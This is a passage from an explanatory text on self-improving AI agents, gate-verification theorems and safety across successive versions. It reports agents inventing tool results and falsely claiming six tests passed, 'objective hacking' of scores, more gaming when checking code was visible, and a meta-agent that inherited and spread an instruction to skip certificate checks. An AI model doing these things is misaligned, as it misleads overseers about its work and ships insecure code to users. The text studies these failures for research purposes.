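The agents could also game a test. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and made up the result without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although none had run. Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for a remedy. They made real tool calls produce special markers, and treated markers written by the model itself as a sign of invented tool use. On each of three tasks, a version of the agent could earn one point for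 avoiding invented tool use and another for using real tools throughout.

After 150 rounds, one version averaged 1.67 points per task without gaming the score, and another reached the maximum of 2. Zhang and colleagues also report a case of "objective hacking" in this experiment, in which an agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem. This kind of check is open to such hacking because a model that never sees the markers cannot copy them, so it can keep inventing results unnoticed. The agents could not see the checking code while modifying themselves. Gaming was more frequent when they were allowed to see it.

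### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A high-scoring version of an agent may have poor descendants, while a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving.

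They therefore rate a version by its "clade", a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they want is the expected quality of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. They estimate it from the tests so far:

estimate for version a = tests passed in a's clade / all tests taken in a's clade

Suppose each version takes 20 tests. Version A passes 12, and its two children pass 4 and 5. Version B passes only 8, but its child passes 14 and its grandchild 17. A's own score is higher than B's, 60% to 40%, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has a pass rate of 65%, compared with 35% for A's. The system is therefore more likely to choose B to produce the next child.

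The system chooses a parent partly at random. For each version, it draws a success rate that is plausible given the passes and failures in that version's clade, then picks the version with the highest draw. As the budget runs out, the draws stay closer to the estimated success rates, so the system explores less. It also decides separately whether to create a version or test an existing one. In the older systems, a new version that failed nine tasks in a row could keep being tested while a more promising one waited.

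At the end, the system picks the version with the highest cautious estimate of its pass rate. If that estimate is the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability, a version that passes 60 of 100 tests gets about 0.52, and one that passes 4 of 5 gets about 0.42. The system therefore picks the first version because it has more evidence, although its raw pass rate is lower.

This method resembles Hibbard's self-modeling agent, which values a past action by the utilities that followed it. Both have the weakness that a new version has no descendants, so its rating depends entirely on its own tests. The estimate is also an average over the clade, whereas the target is the clade's best member. Wang and colleagues bring the average closer to the target by testing successful versions more often, which gives them more weight.

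They also prove that exact knowledge of the target quantity would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's quality matters.
- Tests are repeatable, and earlier events do not affect them.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each modification uses one unit of the budget.

These assumptions remove much of the difficulty of the Gödel machine's task. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, uses up some of it with every step of its search, and collects rewards along the way, as the greenhouse controller would. The theorem therefore supports using the clade as a guide for developing agents in a laboratory, where someone can reset the tests.

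In the 2026 results on SWE-bench Verified, the best version solved 56.67% of the tasks, while the best versions from two older methods, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, solved 50% and 53.33%. The lead is small. On a set of 60 tasks, it would be four tasks over one method and two over the other. Wang and colleagues report that their method used 2.38 times less processor time. The other older method, SICA, ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

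The evidence that clades predict improvement is stronger. The clade estimate correlated with the long-term success of a version's line at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks, compared with at most 0.44 for the older guides. In a different setting, with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a version that the system had developed with GPT-5 mini matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

### No automatic gate is always right

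Tests on finitely many tasks can mislead, but a better gate, meaning a program that approves or refuses each new version, might seem able to solve the problem. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a paper of October 2026, prove that no gate can always be right. They ask for a gate V that always finishes and has two properties:

- It is sound, meaning that it approves only improvements.
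- It is complete, meaning that it approves every improvement.

The example uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete for this score.

Suppose such a gate V exists. Let p be a current program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if V approves and 1 if V refuses. The program q always stops because V does.

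V cannot be both sound and complete. If V approves q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V refuses q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

A greenhouse version of q would keep the temperature in range if the gate refused it and leave the valve closed if the gate approved it. This is the same trick that defeated the routine for forecasting the controller's next action, applied here to a judgment of quality. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one computable behaviour scores higher than another.

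Moser and colleagues say that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have the property and others don't. For a fixed p, "better than p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues' proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate by using the gate's own verdict. They compare this to an agent that learns what a reviewer rewards and optimises for that instead of real improvement.

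An easier task is to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. Rice's theorem does not directly cover this task, but Theorem 2 shows that no search program can always do it either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Let the list consist of a program q followed by endless copies of p, which scores 0. The program q runs the search and outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q is no improvement. If it doesn't, the search has missed q, which is the only improvement on the list.

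Letting the gate toss coins does not help. Suppose a gate always stops and is wrong with probability at most 1/3. Another program could follow every sequence of the gate's coin tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate approves, and approve whenever that is at least 1/2. This program would never be wrong, which contradicts Theorem 1. Hiding the gate's code may prevent an agent from writing q, but q still exists, and an agent can learn about a hidden gate from its decisions. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

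These worst-case results don't show that a gate will often be wrong about the programs an agent is likely to propose. It is also easy to have one property without the other, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Schmidhuber's rule gives a more useful sound gate, if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires proofs in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many improvements under their score. A program can list everything such a gate approves. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a complete list of true improvements. No program can produce a complete list, because that would include listing the programs that never stop.

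### A time limit restores the guarantee but hides losses

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate uses a time limit and considers finitely many proposals. Let the measured score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search program can run the current program for up to T steps, do the same for each of the first B proposals, and return the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. Generating each proposal also needs a time limit. Theorem 3 states that this search always finishes, returns only programs that raise the measured score, and finds one whenever the B proposals include one.

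The program q no longer defeats the search. It would have to run the whole search before answering, but the search takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and its measured score is 0.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, if the number of steps and the possible observations are finite, the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and the agent has a computing limit at each step. Like Hibbard's decision procedure, the guarantee can still require too much computation. Even an hour of thermometer readings has too many possible sequences to check, so a practical test has to sample them.

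Even an exhaustive test guarantees only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which every change raises the measured score and lowers the true one. In an example with ten tasks, the starting program solves all ten correctly, but none within the time limit. Each later version solves one more task in time but no longer solves another.

| Version | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved too slowly to count | Solved in all (true score) |
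|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A gate that judges the measured score perfectly accepts all five changes, even though no program in the chain inspects the gate or tries to deceive it. Unlike the chain of Tětek and colleagues, in which the agent tolerates a small loss, this chain contains no error by the gate's standard. Occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss in this chain.

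The damage is limited in this example because a program earns points only for tasks it solves in time, so its measured score can't exceed its true one. The experiment on invented tool use lacks this protection, since a version can earn points without solving the problem.

### Modifications that carry proofs

A designer who can't prove that a change is an improvement might still demand a proof that it preserves something important. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes systems with three parts: a program that can change, a proposer, and a gate that admits a change only with suitable evidence. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. In her main example, the evidence is a proof, and a small proof checker verifies every step.

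The example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level treats part of the level below as data, including the rule for applying a function to its inputs, so code can change the rule used to run it. The gate requires each change to be a "conservative extension", which adds behaviour without altering what already worked. The proof checker is Lean.

In the original language, the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number in that position multiply whatever follows, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts this change because ordinary expressions keep their values. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The system rejects it because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no proof of conservative extension can exist.

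A program can also propose changes to the gate's policy, but these must pass the gate one level up. The proof checker stays fixed, so no version has to prove it sound, which Löb's theorem would make difficult. People vouch for the checker from outside, as they do for PA in Payor's program.

Conservative extension is a strict requirement for an agent that needs to correct its mistakes. If the greenhouse controller opens the valve halfway at 31 degrees when it should close it, fixing the mistake changes existing behaviour, so the gate would reject the fix. Amin's scheme allows other policies, and a designer could instead require a proof that every new version keeps the valve closed above 30 degrees. Tests could then decide which permitted version heats the greenhouse best. The gate would reject any version that broke the rule, whatever its benchmark score, but the rule would protect only against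 the dangers its author had thought of.

Amin leaves open how to reason in general about languages that change in this way, and which combinations of program and gate cannot work.

### Safety across successive versions

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, watched the code changes, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. However, the scores that determined which agents became parents measured only programming success. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour from one version to the next.

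The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how this can happen. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent performs tasks and a "meta-agent" modifies both the task agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the benchmark that used self-signed security certificates. A certificate normally lets a program check that it has connected to the right website, but anyone can make a self-signed one. The meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check.

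Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks that were not used in their development. They continued to do so after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Cleaning the benchmark removes the reason to add such an instruction, but there is no reason to delete an existing one unless some task penalises insecure code.

Successors can also get worse without deliberate poisoning. Pu and colleagues cite work in which harmless additional training or accumulated experience weakened a model's safety. In other work they cite, the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. They find that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own method of improvement focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene. To isolate the effect of a revised method, they propose comparing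 two continuations from the same version with equal budgets.

The agents in these systems have at most a rudimentary self-model. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its own code and the logs of its past tests to propose a change, but a fixed procedure that it cannot edit decides what enters the archive. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search program, not the agents, keeps the record of how each line of descendants performs. The meta-agent in Hyperagents can rewrite its own method of improvement, but that does not mean it can predict what its successors will do with the new method. Even an agent that foresaw the insecure code would have a reason to drop the instruction only if its goals treated that code as bad.
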